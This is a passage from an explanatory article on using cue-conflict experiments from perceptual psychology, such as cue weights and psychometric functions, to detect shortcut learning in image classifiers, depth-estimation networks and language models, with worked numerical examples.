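# Cue-conflict experiments from perceptual psychology as a way to find shortcuts in AI models

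## Shortcuts, cues and why a test score does not separate them

A cue-conflict experiment is a test in which two sources of information point to different answers, so an observer's answer shows which source it followed. Perceptual psychologists devised the method to study human perception. Since about 2018 researchers have also used it on AI models, at first on programs that name the object in a photograph and more recently on language models. They usually want to find out whether a model that answers correctly is relying on the information its designers intended.

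A *cue* is a property of the input that gives information about the right answer. In a photograph of a cow, the animal's outline is a cue to the label "cow", and so is the grass, because most photographs of cows include grass. The *intended cue* is the information that the designers or users want the model to base its answer on, in this case the animal. A *shortcut* is reliance on an unintended cue, which works on the usual data but fails when the cue no longer indicates the right answer.

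The modern usage of "shortcut" comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They describe shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, and they group many separate failures under that term. One network recognised cows on grass but missed them on a beach. Another detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. In another of the paper's examples, rats in a maze seemed to tell apart subtle colours that their eyes should barely register, but they were smelling the paint, and the ability vanished when the experimenters controlled for smell.

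Which cue is "intended" depends on people, and nothing in a set of cow photographs marks the grass as the wrong thing to look at. This may be part of the reason the field still has no unified formal definition of shortcut learning, a gap that *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) criticizes. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) attempts a definition by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks during training, and carries none in deployment. This definition fits the pneumonia case well but the cow case badly, since the animal alone settles the label and the grass can't add anything to it. The looser definition, based on what people intend, covers both cases.

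### Why the score is silent

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy example, in which they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: using shape, using location, or counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The network scored very well on new pictures made in the same way, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers varied the locations, which showed that it had learned to use location.

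Testing on the new pictures could not have revealed this, because location and shape agreed in all of them. The standard way to test a model is to use a random part of the data set aside before training, so any accidental agreement between cues in the training data also appears in the test data.

Real data usually contain a few examples in which the shortcut and the label disagree, but these help less than one might hope. Suppose a model has to sort photographs into waterbirds and landbirds, and the background matches the label in 95% of the test photographs (water behind waterbirds, land behind landbirds). A model that uses only the background scores 95%. So does a model that uses only the bird and misclassifies one in twenty, whatever the background. On 100 photographs in which background and label disagree, the first model would get all 100 wrong, while the second would get about 95 right.

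| What the answers follow | Ordinary test photographs | 100 conflict photographs |
|---|---|---|
| The background only | 95% | 0% |
| The bird only | 95% | 95% |
| The background half the time, the bird otherwise | 95% | 47.5% |

In general, if the answers follow the background on a share *w* of the photographs and the bird on the rest, the ordinary score is 0.95*w* + 0.95(1 − *w*). This is 95% for every *w*, so the ordinary score gives no information about *w*. The conflict score is 0.95(1 − *w*), which falls from 95% to 0 as *w* rises from 0 to 1. The ordinary score is still needed to detect a model that guesses at random. Such a model gets about 50% on the conflict photographs, which is hard to tell from the 47.5% of a model with *w* = 0.5, but its ordinary score is 50% rather than 95%.

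Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) built a real version of this example in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Their dataset, Waterbirds, consists of photographed birds pasted onto new backgrounds. *Just Train Twice* (2021), which reuses the data, reports that 95% of the waterbirds in the training images appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, in the ordinary way, and it reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. When they stopped training early, accuracy was 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst combination, which is close to the result for the imaginary model that ignores the bird.

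The average stays high because it reflects the training mix, in which the awkward combinations are rare. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes this weighting and acknowledges that it hides differences between groups. Scoring each group separately helps, but doesn't fully solve the problem. In the same paper, changing the mix of species inside the rare group made PDE, a rival training method with slightly better worst-group accuracy on the original images, drop by about 34.7%. Natural exceptions are also few, and they may be unusual in other ways. A duck photographed far from water might also be further from the camera, which would be a *confound*, something that changes along with the cue and could explain the result. These problems are a reason to build the exceptions on purpose.

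A model may settle for a cue that is right 95% of the time, even when a better one is in the picture, because the weaker cue is easier to extract. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate how reliably a cue indicates the label (its predictivity) from how easily a model can extract it (its availability). They generated images containing a circle and a square, with the colour of each shape carrying information about the label, and made the circle bigger. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, leaned towards the circle even when the square was the better predictor, which shows that training doesn't always find the most reliable cue. Backgrounds in photographs are also big, so a classifier might favour them for the same reason, though this experiment doesn't prove that any particular classifier does.

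A model's test score can rise while the model is learning a shortcut. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) followed an agent that learned to search the web for answers to factual questions. Its accuracy rose from about 45% to about 75% over 30 training steps. During the same training, it came to associate an irrelevant cue with searching, and this association carried over to mathematics problems. The agent formed no such association for a Python tool that it never learned to use well. The paper hypothesizes that competence with a tool helps make the shortcut possible.

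### Conflict, suppression and general robustness

People often confuse the different ways of going beyond the ordinary test score. The bird photographs are enough to show how they differ.

Pasting a duck onto a forest background produces a **cue conflict**, a stimulus in which two cues point to different answers. The tester records which cue the answer follows. The best-known conflicts set an object's shape against its surface texture, but the method also applies beyond pictures of objects. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) applies it to robots that act on spoken or written instructions. In training, each task came with its own irrelevant visual cue. In the test, the researchers crossed them, so that the instruction called for one task and the visual cue suggested another. They report how often the robot completed the instructed task and a "shortcut rate", the percentage of crossed episodes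 in which it attempted the task that the visual cue suggested. Each episode counts as a success, a shortcut or neither, for instance if the robot fumbles. This is an advantage over the two-label bird task, where every error looks like following the background.

Painting the background grey is an example of **cue suppression**, which means removing or weakening one cue and measuring how much performance falls. Unlike a cue-conflict experiment, it doesn't make cues point to different answers. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, did this for several cues. They shuffled patches of an image to break up shape, smoothed it to weaken texture, and removed its colour, each time dividing the accuracy on the altered images by the accuracy on the untouched ones. The weakness of this method is that a transformation may destroy more than the cue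 it targets. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that a large drop can mean heavy reliance on a cue, heavy damage to the image, or both.

Adding fog to the whole photograph is a **general robustness test**. It doesn't test a hypothesis about a particular cue, and the fog hides the duck and the lake alike. The standard example is ImageNet-C, introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, snow and pixelation, at five levels of severity to the test images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each kind, the tester adds up a model's error rates over the five levels and divides by the total for an older network, AlexNet. ResNet-50 averages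 76.7 on a scale where AlexNet is 100. These scores are useful for someone choosing a network for a foggy road, but they don't show which cues the network used.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. On ordinary ImageNet images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Networks with nearly identical scores on ordinary images therefore behaved differently on pixelated ones, but the pixelation test doesn't show how the networks differed.

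Their language experiment tested for a specific cue, the association between gender and profession. They trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to rate how similar two sentences are, and all 100 agreed with human ratings about equally well (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90). They then compared how similar each version rated sentences such as "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking". The correlation between the resulting gender associations and the real share of women in each profession was only 0.3 in some versions but reached 0.7 in others. A shortcut may therefore belong to a single trained copy rather than to a type of model, which is a reason to be careful about claims that begin "BERT relies on".

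### What a black-box tester gets back

A *black-box test* uses only inputs and outputs, not the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) or its internal activity. It is the only kind of test available to most people outside the companies that build the leading models. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, think black-box access should be the minimum that an outside auditor gets, partly because the evidence definitely comes from the system under test. Some months earlier, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, had argued that it is not enough for a rigorous audit, because the results depend on which inputs the tester thought of and the tester can't separate the model from any filters the company has added. Both points apply to cue-conflict tests.

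How much a tester can measure also depends on what comes back:

- **A label.** The tester can count how often each cue wins over many items. A single item gives one bit of evidence at best, and a cue that weakens the model's confidence without changing its answer leaves no trace.
- **Probabilities.** Suppose "waterbird" falls from 0.98 to 0.60 when the lake becomes a forest. The label is the same and the background plainly had an effect. Probabilities let the tester measure that effect item by item.
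- **Free text.** The model can give an answer that matches neither cue, or remark that the picture looks odd, which a fixed list of labels would hide. Someone then has to sort the replies, and the sorting rules can introduce errors of their own.
- **Written reasoning.** The tester can check whether the text mentions the cue, and compare that with what happens to the answer when the cue changes. A mention is not proof that the cue decided the answer, and silence is not proof that it didn't.

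Probabilities are a borderline case. Casper and colleagues, like Cen and Alur, class them as "grey-box" access, a limited view of the model's inner workings. When a provider sends them along with the answer, a tester can treat them as one more output, but providers often don't send them. Reasoning models do not support log probabilities (the logarithms of these numbers), according to an error message quoted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reports getting them from GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off. A user on Google's developer forum reports, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did. These are users' reports about particular models and settings, and the details will change. Without probabilities, a tester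 can ask the same question many times and count the answers. This is slower and less precise. With 100 independent repeats, the estimated frequency of an answer that comes up half the time has a standard error of five percentage points.

A model's full written reasoning has also become harder to get. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while Claude 4 models return a summary. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says in its documentation that the visible text is never the raw chain of thought. A summary may therefore omit a cue that the original reasoning mentioned.

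### From a constructed conflict to ordinary work

Everything so far favours building conflicts, but a model that follows a cue in a constructed conflict does not necessarily use that cue in ordinary work. When is it justified to conclude that it does?

A conflict test can make a bird classifier look better or worse than it is. A classifier that follows the background in all 100 conflict photographs might still be able to identify the bird when the background doesn't contradict it. If so, painting the backgrounds of ordinary photographs grey would hardly change its score. Another classifier might follow the bird in all 100 but rely on the background whenever the bird is small or dark, which may be often in ordinary photographs. The testers would miss this if they chose only large, sharp birds for the conflict photographs.

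A model can use an unstable cue without making errors because of it. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) analyses an exactly solvable case with one stable cue and one unstable cue. Training pulls the model towards the unstable cue, but the stable cue can still dominate, and then the model makes no errors even where the unstable cue reverses. It is therefore a separate claim that a shortcut was available in the training data, that the model adopted it, and that the model will fail on some new set of inputs. A cue-conflict test gives the most direct evidence on whether the model adopted the shortcut, and only for inputs reasonably similar to those in the test.

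## How perceptual psychology finds out which cue an observer uses

A tester who sees only a model's outputs is in much the same position as a psychologist studying a person. The psychologist can't watch the brain weigh one cue against another, and asking the observer is little help, since people often don't know which cue they followed. Psychologists therefore change the stimulus in controlled steps and infer from the choices which cue the observer used. In good conditions they can also estimate a *cue weight*, the share of a judgement that one cue determines.

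### From choices to a curve

To measure how precisely someone can judge the height of a bar by touch, psychologists usually use a *forced choice*, a task in which the observer must pick one of a fixed set of answers. Asking for a height in millimetres gives messy data, because people use numbers differently. *Ideal-Observer Models of Cue Integration* (Landy, Banks and Knill, 2011) explains the method using a 2002 experiment on vision and touch by Marc Ernst and Martin Banks. In the touch-only part, the observer felt two bars, one after the other, for a second each, and had to choose the taller. The standard bar was always 55 mm tall, while the height of the comparison bar changed from trial to trial.

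Plotting how often the observer chose the comparison against its height gives an S-shaped curve. This is a *psychometric function*, the curve relating the strength of a stimulus to the probability of a given response. A cumulative normal curve fitted Ernst and Banks's data well:

P(comparison chosen) = Φ((*x* − PSE) / *T*)

Here *x* is the comparison's height and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The PSE, or *point of subjective equality*, is the stimulus value at which the observer chooses each option half the time. *T*, the discrimination threshold, is how far above the PSE the comparison must be for the observer to choose it on 84% of trials. For touch, *T* was about 0.085 times the bar's height, or 4.7 mm. An unbiased observer with that threshold would choose a 55 mm comparison half the time, a 59.7 mm one 84% of the time and a 50.3 mm one 16% of the time.

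The whole curve moves sideways if the standard starts to seem taller or shorter, and gets flatter if the observer becomes less precise. Cue-conflict experiments mainly measure sideways shifts, so a shift caused by anything other than the cues is a problem. Suppose an observer judges whichever bar comes second as 2 mm taller than it is. If the comparison always came second, the PSE would be 53 mm instead of 55 mm, purely because of the order. *Counterbalancing* means varying a nuisance factor, such as the order, equally across conditions so that its effect cancels out. With the comparison second on half the trials, the PSE returns to 55 mm, though the curve becomes slightly flatter. Ernst and Banks randomised the order, which has nearly the same effect over many trials.

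There are two common ways to choose the comparisons. In the *method of constant stimuli*, the experimenter fixes a set of values in advance and presents each one many times in random order. This traces the whole curve but takes many trials. An early depth experiment by Landy, Maloney and Young, *Psychophysical estimation of the human depth combination rule*, used seven comparison depths with 100 trials at each, so a single PSE required 700 judgements.

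In a *staircase*, the experimenter chooses each comparison according to the previous answers. If the observer picked the comparison as taller, the next one is a step shorter, and otherwise it is a step taller. The sequence soon stays close to the PSE. To find a threshold, the experimenter can wait for two "taller" answers in a row before shortening the comparison. The sequence then settles where two in a row has a probability of one half. If *p* is the probability of a single "taller" answer, then *p*² = 0.5 and *p* is about 71%. A staircase wastes few trials on comparisons that are obviously taller or shorter, but it gives less information about the shape of the curve.

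### Setting one cue against another

In 1964 Irvin Rock and Jack Victor had people grasp a square while looking at it through a lens that made it look like a rectangle. Sight and touch normally agree about a square, but the lens made them disagree. The shape people perceived followed vision almost completely, a result known as visual capture.

Vision does not always dominate touch. When people judge how rough a surface is, they rely on vision and touch about equally. The way observers have to answer can also affect which cue appears to dominate. For size, later experimenters found that touch dominated when observers picked out a matching size by feel, and vision dominated when they did so by eye.

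Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones applied the same logic to words in 1988. They showed children an unfamiliar object, called it by an invented name such as "dax", and asked which other objects were daxes. According to a Macmillan textbook figure adapted from their work, children mostly chose the object with the same shape, even if its texture or size was different. Because the word is invented, no choice is wrong. The task therefore measures which cue children prefer when two cues conflict, not whether they can see texture.

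### Measuring how much each cue counts

A conflict can show which cue has more influence, but often both contribute. In *A Statistical Framework for Robust Fusion of Depth Information*, Maloney and Landy (1989) proposed a model in which people estimate depth by taking a weighted average of the estimates from different cues, such as texture, motion and the difference between the two eyes' images. The weights depend on information about how reliable each cue is in the scene, and experimenters can estimate them from people's judgements.

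The technique for doing so is *perturbation analysis*: change one cue slightly and measure how far the overall judgement moves. Landy, Maloney and colleagues (1995), in *Measurement and Modeling of Depth Cue Combination*, derive the weight in a few lines. The observer compares two displays. In the mixed display, cue 1 indicates a depth *d* and cue 2 indicates *d* + Δ, where Δ is the size of the conflict. In the consistent display, both cues indicate the same depth *d*′. The experimenter varies *d*′ until the observer chooses each display half the time. The displays then look equally deep, so

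*d*′ = *w*₁*d* + *w*₂(*d* + Δ)

Because the weights sum to 1, the right-hand side equals *d* + *w*₂Δ, which gives

*w*₂ = (*d*′ − *d*) / Δ

The weight is the shift in the point of subjective equality divided by the size of the conflict. It should lie between 0 and 1, and a value clearly outside that range would be evidence against the averaging model.

The consistent display provides a measure of perceived depth, so observers don't have to rate depth with a number. If their ratings grew exponentially with the depth they saw, a rule that adds cues would look like one that multiplies them. The cues also need to be in common units before anyone can average them. When one object partly hides another, the overlap shows which is nearer but not by how much, so it gives no depth in centimetres to average.

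In the early depth experiment, Landy and colleagues showed two computer-drawn half-cylinders side by side, covered in dark spots and rocking back and forth. The observer pressed a key to choose the deeper one. The spots provided a texture cue, because they looked squashed where the surface curved away, and a motion cue, because they moved as the cylinder rocked. To make the cues indicate different depths, the researchers computed the spots for a cylinder of one depth and then stretched them onto a cylinder of another. They also randomised the speed and extent of the rocking so that the observer couldn't choose the display with the faster spots without judging depth.

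Motion in the mixed display always indicated a depth of 6.6 cm, while texture indicated depths from 4.4 to 8.8 cm. The matching depths, plotted against texture depth, fell on a straight line with a slope of 0.62, so texture had a weight of 0.62. Raising the texture depth by 2.2 cm moved the match by about 1.4 cm. When the researchers made the spots irregular, and so a poorer guide to depth, the weight fell to 0.41. Still more irregular spots lowered it to 0.18. The only observer was one of the researchers, so the exact figures may not hold for other people.

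Young, Landy and Maloney found the same pattern in *A perturbation analysis of depth perception from combinations of texture and motion* (1993). Noise in either cue made observers give more weight to the other.

An observer who never combines the cues could produce a similar weight by using texture alone on roughly 62% of trials and motion alone on the rest. Such switching would make the psychometric function a blend of two curves, one for each cue, which gets flatter as the conflict grows. Averaging would instead shift the function sideways without changing its slope. The curves in the early experiment kept their slope, which points to averaging.

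### Why a reliable cue gets more weight

Suppose that each cue gives an estimate that is right on average, and that the errors are independent and normally distributed. The most precise way to combine the estimates is then to weight each cue by its reliability, meaning its inverse variance. Each cue's weight is its inverse variance divided by the sum of the inverse variances:

*w*ᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) / Σⱼ(1/σⱼ²)

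For two cues, this follows because the variance of the average, *w*²σ₁² + (1 − *w*)²σ₂², is smallest when *w* = σ₂²/(σ₁² + σ₂²).

If two cues have standard deviations of 1 and 2, their inverse variances are 1 and 0.25. Dividing each by their sum, 1.25, gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If the first cue indicates 100 and the second 110, the estimate is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 110 = 102. An experimenter who didn't know the weights could recover them by finding a stimulus whose cues agree and that looks equal to the conflicting one. It would be at 102, a shift of 2 from the first cue's value. The cues differ by 10, so the second cue's weight is 2/10 = 0.2.

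The combined estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.89, slightly lower than that of the good cue alone. A plain average of the two cues would have a standard deviation of about 1.12, which is worse than using only the good cue.

Ernst and Banks tested whether people behave this way. Their observers looked at a raised bar through 3D glasses while devices attached to the thumb and finger simulated its feel, so the seen and felt heights could differ. The researchers first measured thresholds for each sense alone, adding different amounts of noise to the visual display. The visual threshold rose from 0.04 times the bar's height without noise to 0.2 times with the most noise, while the threshold for touch was 0.085 times the height. With these rounded averages, the formula predicts a visual weight of about 0.82 without noise and 0.15 with the most noise.

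The weights measured in the conflict trials were close to the predictions. The thresholds for seeing and feeling the bar together were also close, which helps rule out that observers were switching between the senses, because switching would not improve precision. The judgement depended almost entirely on vision when vision was clear, and on touch when vision was noisy. On this account, Rock and Victor's result reflects the precision of vision in their task rather than a fixed ranking of the senses.

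The 2011 review by Landy and colleagues lists many similar results for small conflicts, and a few studies in which people's weights were not optimal. Landy and colleagues also stress that weights change with conditions. For example, depth estimates from the two eyes' images become less precise with distance, so their weight should fall as a surface moves away, and a weight measured at one distance may not hold at another.

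### Small conflicts and total conflicts

Ernst and Banks never let the seen and felt heights differ by more than 6 mm, about 11% of the bar's height. Psychologists keep conflicts small because an observer may discard a cue that disagrees too much with the others, and then the result no longer shows how the observer normally combines cues.

Discarding a conflicting cue can be sensible. If five cues put an object 2 metres away and a sixth puts it at 20, the sixth is probably wrong. With only two cues there is no majority, but averaging them can still give an absurd result. If one cue indicates a surface facing the observer and another indicates a surface slanted by 60 degrees, the average of 30 degrees fits neither. The cues may also come from different sources. People hear a sound as closer to a nearby visual event than it is, which is how ventriloquism works. When the sound and the visual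 event are far apart, people perceive two sources and the effect disappears.

A large conflict between cues can give a badly misleading estimate of the weight an observer normally gives each one. People often see an ellipse as a slanted circle, and in some conditions they give this shape cue about as much weight as the difference between the two eyes' images. When the two cues disagree strongly, the object is more likely to be an actual ellipse, and the shape cue can lose nearly all its influence, as Knill found in 2007. Girshick and Banks found in 2009 that perception followed texture in some large conflicts and the difference between the two eyes' images in others, but fell between the cues when the conflict was small.

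The evidence on large conflicts is mixed. Landy and colleagues discuss a 1986 experiment by Dosher, Sperling and Wurst in which a simple additive rule worked even for strong conflicts, and they say the reason is unclear. An experimenter can measure the weight at several conflict sizes to check whether it stays the same. Very small conflicts make the weight less precise, because its uncertainty is the uncertainty in the PSE divided by the conflict size, Δ. If the PSE is uncertain by 0.3 mm, the weight is uncertain by 0.05 with a 6 mm conflict and by 0.3 with a 1 mm conflict.

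The "dax" task is a different kind of experiment, a total conflict, in which each cue points to a different category and there may be no category halfway between them. The experimenter counts how often the observer's answer follows each cue, but this count is not a cue weight. Suppose the observer with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 had to answer either "100" or "110", whichever was nearer to the combined estimate. The estimates would centre on 102 with a standard deviation of 0.89, so the answer would be "100" on more than 99.9% of trials. The second cue would look irrelevant despite having a fifth of the weight. If the cues had standard deviations of 1 and 1.1, their weights would be about 0.55 and 0.45, yet the answer would follow the first cue about 74% of the time.

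Total conflicts are still useful because they are easy to build, need no common scale for the cues, and suit naming tasks, where the answer is a category. But they measure which cue an observer prefers when the cues disagree unusually strongly, and an observer who always uses both cues could give answers that mostly match one of them.

### What a cue weight assumes

Reading a weight off a shift in the PSE, and comparing it with the formula, depends on several assumptions:

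1. The experimenter can vary each cue separately. This is sometimes impossible to do perfectly. The two eyes' images can't differ in a useful way unless the surface has visible markings, and markings are also texture. Researchers have used sparse random dots, whose texture is almost useless for judging slant.
2. The observer is stable. Practice, fatigue or adaptation can change the weights during the experiment. In a 2001 study by Adams, Banks and van Ee, people wore a lens that made flat surfaces look slanted by about 10 degrees, and after six days the surfaces looked flat again. Ernst and Banks gave no feedback, mixed the conflicts in random order, and ran half the single-cue trials before the conflict trials and half after.
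3. The observer is unaware of the manipulation. Someone who notices it may decide to trust one cue, or try to guess what the experimenter wants. Ernst and Banks questioned their four observers afterwards, and none had noticed a conflict.
4. The single-cue measurements capture the precision that each cue has when both are present. The experimenter doesn't need them to measure a weight, but does need them to judge whether it is optimal. Noise that enters after the cues are combined distorts them. If such noise had a standard deviation of 2 in the worked example, the single-cue variances would appear to be 5 and 8 instead of 1 and 4, and the predicted weights would be 0.62 and 0.38 instead of 0.8 and 0.2.

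Even when an experimenter controls two cues separately, the observer may also be using a third. Suppose an observer gives texture a weight of 0.5, motion 0.3, and the flatness of the computer screen 0.2. The screen makes the mixed and consistent displays look flatter by the same proportion, so comparing them doesn't reveal its influence. The displays match at *d*′ = *d* + (0.5/0.8)Δ, and the experimenter reports a texture weight of 0.625, which is texture's share of the weight given to texture and motion, leaving out the screen.

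Buckley and Frisby encountered this kind of problem in 1993. Their observers judged the depth of ridges, shown either on a computer screen or as real objects made of textured card on wooden forms. Both texture and the difference between the two eyes' images (disparity) affected judgements of the screen ridges, but disparity dominated for the real ridges. This is probably because blur and the eye's focusing indicate a flat surface when the ridge is on a screen, but the true shape when it is a real object. In a follow-up, observers looked through pinholes, which make everything about equally sharp. The results for the screen ridges stayed the same, and the results for the real ridges became similar to them.

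## Vertical position as a cue to distance

A single photograph lacks motion and a second view for the other eye, two of the cues people used in the depth experiments just described. People can still judge distance from what psychologists call pictorial cues. Objects farther away on the ground appear higher in the picture, nearer to the horizon. They also look smaller and more finely textured, and nearer objects can hide parts of them. Converging lines, shading, blur and the bluish haze over distant hills help too.

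Neural networks can also estimate distance from one photograph. In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) investigated which cues these networks use. They treated the network as a black box, changing the images and recording how its estimates changed. They began with MonoDepth, which estimates the depth of every pixel in an image, and used street scenes from KITTI, a standard collection filmed from a moving car. They expected only vertical position and apparent size to matter in these scenes, because the resolution is too low for fine texture or blur, nothing is far enough away for haze, and an object that hides another shows only which is nearer.

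### Two routes to a distance

Take a camera at height *Y* above a flat road, pointing horizontally, with focal length *f* measured in pixels. An object of height *H* at distance *Z* appears *h* pixels tall. The triangle outside the camera (*H* by *Z*) has the same shape as the one inside it (*h* by *f*), so *h*/*f* = *H*/*Z*, and

*Z* = *fH*/*h*

The second route uses the point where the object touches the road. That point is *Y* below the camera and appears *y* pixels below the horizon. The same argument gives *y*/*f* = *Y*/*Z*, so

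*Z* = *fY*/*y*

Suppose the focal length is 700 pixels, the camera is 1.6 m above the road and a car is 1.5 m tall. At 10 m the car is 105 pixels tall and touches the road 112 pixels below the horizon. At 20 m both numbers halve.

Estimating distance from an object's apparent size works only if the network recognises the object and has learned how big such objects are. Estimating it from vertical position works for any object, but requires flat ground and a known camera height and tilt. Both sets of conditions roughly hold in KITTI, so a network could score well on the test using either cue.

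Dividing one formula by the other gives *h*/*y* = *H*/*Y*. The horizon therefore crosses every object on the ground at camera height. *J. J. Gibson's "Ground Theory of Space Perception"* describes this as a scale for human vision. Resizing an object in the picture without moving it makes this ratio wrong for that kind of object, so the two routes conflict.

### The pasted cars

Van Dijk and de Croon cut objects, mostly cars, out of KITTI images and pasted them into other KITTI images where the matching lane was empty. They gave a car at its original size and position a relative distance of 1.0, then increased this to 3.0 in steps of 0.1, in three series. In the first, size and position changed together, so that at 2.0 the car was half as tall and touched the road half as far below the horizon. In the second, only the position changed, and in the third, only the size. They took the distance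 estimate from a flat patch around the car's lights because the car's estimated length might well depend on its apparent size.

When both position and size changed, MonoDepth's estimates stayed close to the correct relative distance. When only position changed, the estimates were slightly too large and more scattered. When only size changed, the estimates stayed the same, and a car shrunk to a third of its size got about the same distance as the full-sized one.

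The first version of the paper tested only MonoDepth and left open whether other networks behave in the same way. The version published at the ICCV conference later in 2019 added three: SfMLearner, Semodepth and LKVOLearner. van Dijk and de Croon found that none of the four registered a change in size alone. The networks had learned in different ways, from stereo pairs, from video or partly from measured depths, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of one training method. (LKVOLearner overestimated distances even when the cues agreed.)

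In the previous section's terms, apparent size had a weight of about zero. The networks might discard a cue that conflicts by a factor of three, but the series began with a conflict of only 10%, and the estimates stayed roughly flat throughout. The position series provides a second check. At 2.0, position indicated double the original distance while size still indicated the original, so averaging the cues would give an estimate below the doubled distance. Three of the four networks gave estimates above it. Size had some influence, since the estimates became more scattered when it was wrong, but the networks don't appear to have averaged the cues.

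The networks may not have made a mistake. A car shrunk to a third of its normal size, but touching the road at the original spot, looks exactly like a half-metre-tall model car at the original distance, and for that object the estimate is right. The networks do not seem to use the fact that cars in traffic are never half a metre tall.

### Tilting the camera

The position route gives the wrong distance if the network misplaces the horizon. In the example above, a car 40 m away touches the road 28 pixels below the horizon. If the camera tilts enough to move the horizon by 10 pixels and the network does not correct for this, the estimate becomes about 62 m or 29 m, depending on the direction of the tilt.

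The horizon in KITTI's images moves by about 10 pixels either way as the car pitches on its suspension. To see whether MonoDepth followed it, van Dijk and de Croon fitted a line to the road in each depth map and extended it to infinite distance, which gives the horizon implied by the estimates. They compared this with the true horizon from laser measurements and found a slope of 0.60. A network that assumed a fixed camera would give a slope of 0, and one that corrected fully for the pitch would give 1.

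Errors in the laser data could have flattened that slope, and the horizon's height varied little between images. So van Dijk and de Croon cropped the images at different heights, which shifts the horizon by a known amount, up to 30 pixels. The slope was then 0.71, which means MonoDepth corrects for only part of the camera's tilt. The other three networks also underestimated the shift. Crops rotated by up to 10 degrees gave a similar result for sideways tilt. In an example on their poster, leaning tree trunks come out upright in the depth map.

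The crops also changed the estimated distances to obstacles. The researchers could check this for only two networks, because the other two estimate depth only up to an unknown scale. Cropping moves a car and the horizon together, so the car's distance below the horizon stays the same. The distance estimates still changed, which suggests that these networks use an object's height in the frame more than its distance from the horizon. People seem to rely more on distance from the horizon. *Influence of Multi-Cue Interaction on Human Depth Perception in Three-Dimensional Space* reports that when experimenters separate the two cues, distance from the horizon usually predicts perceived depth order better than height in the frame does. But people misplace the horizon too, and participants in *The influence of eye level and the horizon on the perception* generally set it too low in pictures.

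### What counts as an obstacle

If the networks need only the point where an object meets the road to estimate its distance, they should handle objects they have never seen. But when Van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog into road images, MonoDepth's depth map showed flat road in place of both objects. Colour, texture or shape could explain this failure, so they tested each in turn.

| Change to the images | Mean relative error | Pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth |
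|---|---|---|
| None | 0.124 | 84.1% |
| Greyscale | 0.130 | 83.1% |
| False colours, original brightness | 0.128 | 81.6% |
| Each object in a flat, unrealistic colour | 0.192 | 71.4% |
| Each object in its class's average colour | 0.244 | 69.1% |

Colour hardly matters, and flat colours in realistic shades gave worse results than flat colours in unrealistic ones. Removing texture makes the results much worse, but flat colours also remove shadows and brightness differences within objects, so the table alone doesn't show that MonoDepth needs texture. It doesn't need a familiar texture, since it detected triangles pasted into the image, including a plain black one, and the distances it gave them seemed to depend on the position of their lowest point. It also detected a car whose middle was missing, but not one whose side or bottom edges were missing.

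In the published version, the researchers narrowed this down by varying the brightness and thickness of a shape's bottom edge over 60 backgrounds. A black edge at least 13 pixels thick brought the estimated distance to within 10% of the estimate for a realistic object. A white edge with similar contrast against the road did not, so contrast alone can't be the cue. In KITTI, nearly every car has a dark shadow underneath. When the researchers added one to the fridge and the dog, MonoDepth detected both, though it detected the fridge only up to the gap between its doors.

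The model depends on both vertical position and shadows. The dependence on shadows is much worse, because vertical position is tied to distance by the geometry of flat ground, while shadows just accompany obstacles in these images. A real fridge on a road is still an obstacle if it has no shadow.

None of this explains why the networks learned to ignore size. Van Dijk and de Croon suggest either a lack of variety in the training images or a property of convolutional networks, which respond to a pattern in much the same way wherever it appears in the image, but not at every size. Later networks may represent depth cues better. *DepthCues* (Danier, Aygün and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 vision models for six depth cues that humans use. For vertical position, the researchers trained a small additional network, a *probe*, to locate the horizon from each model's internal features. Recent models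 did best on average across the six cues, with the depth estimator Depth Anything V2 first, and models with higher scores tended to estimate depth more accurately. Such a probe shows that a model's features contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

### Asking a model which object is nearer

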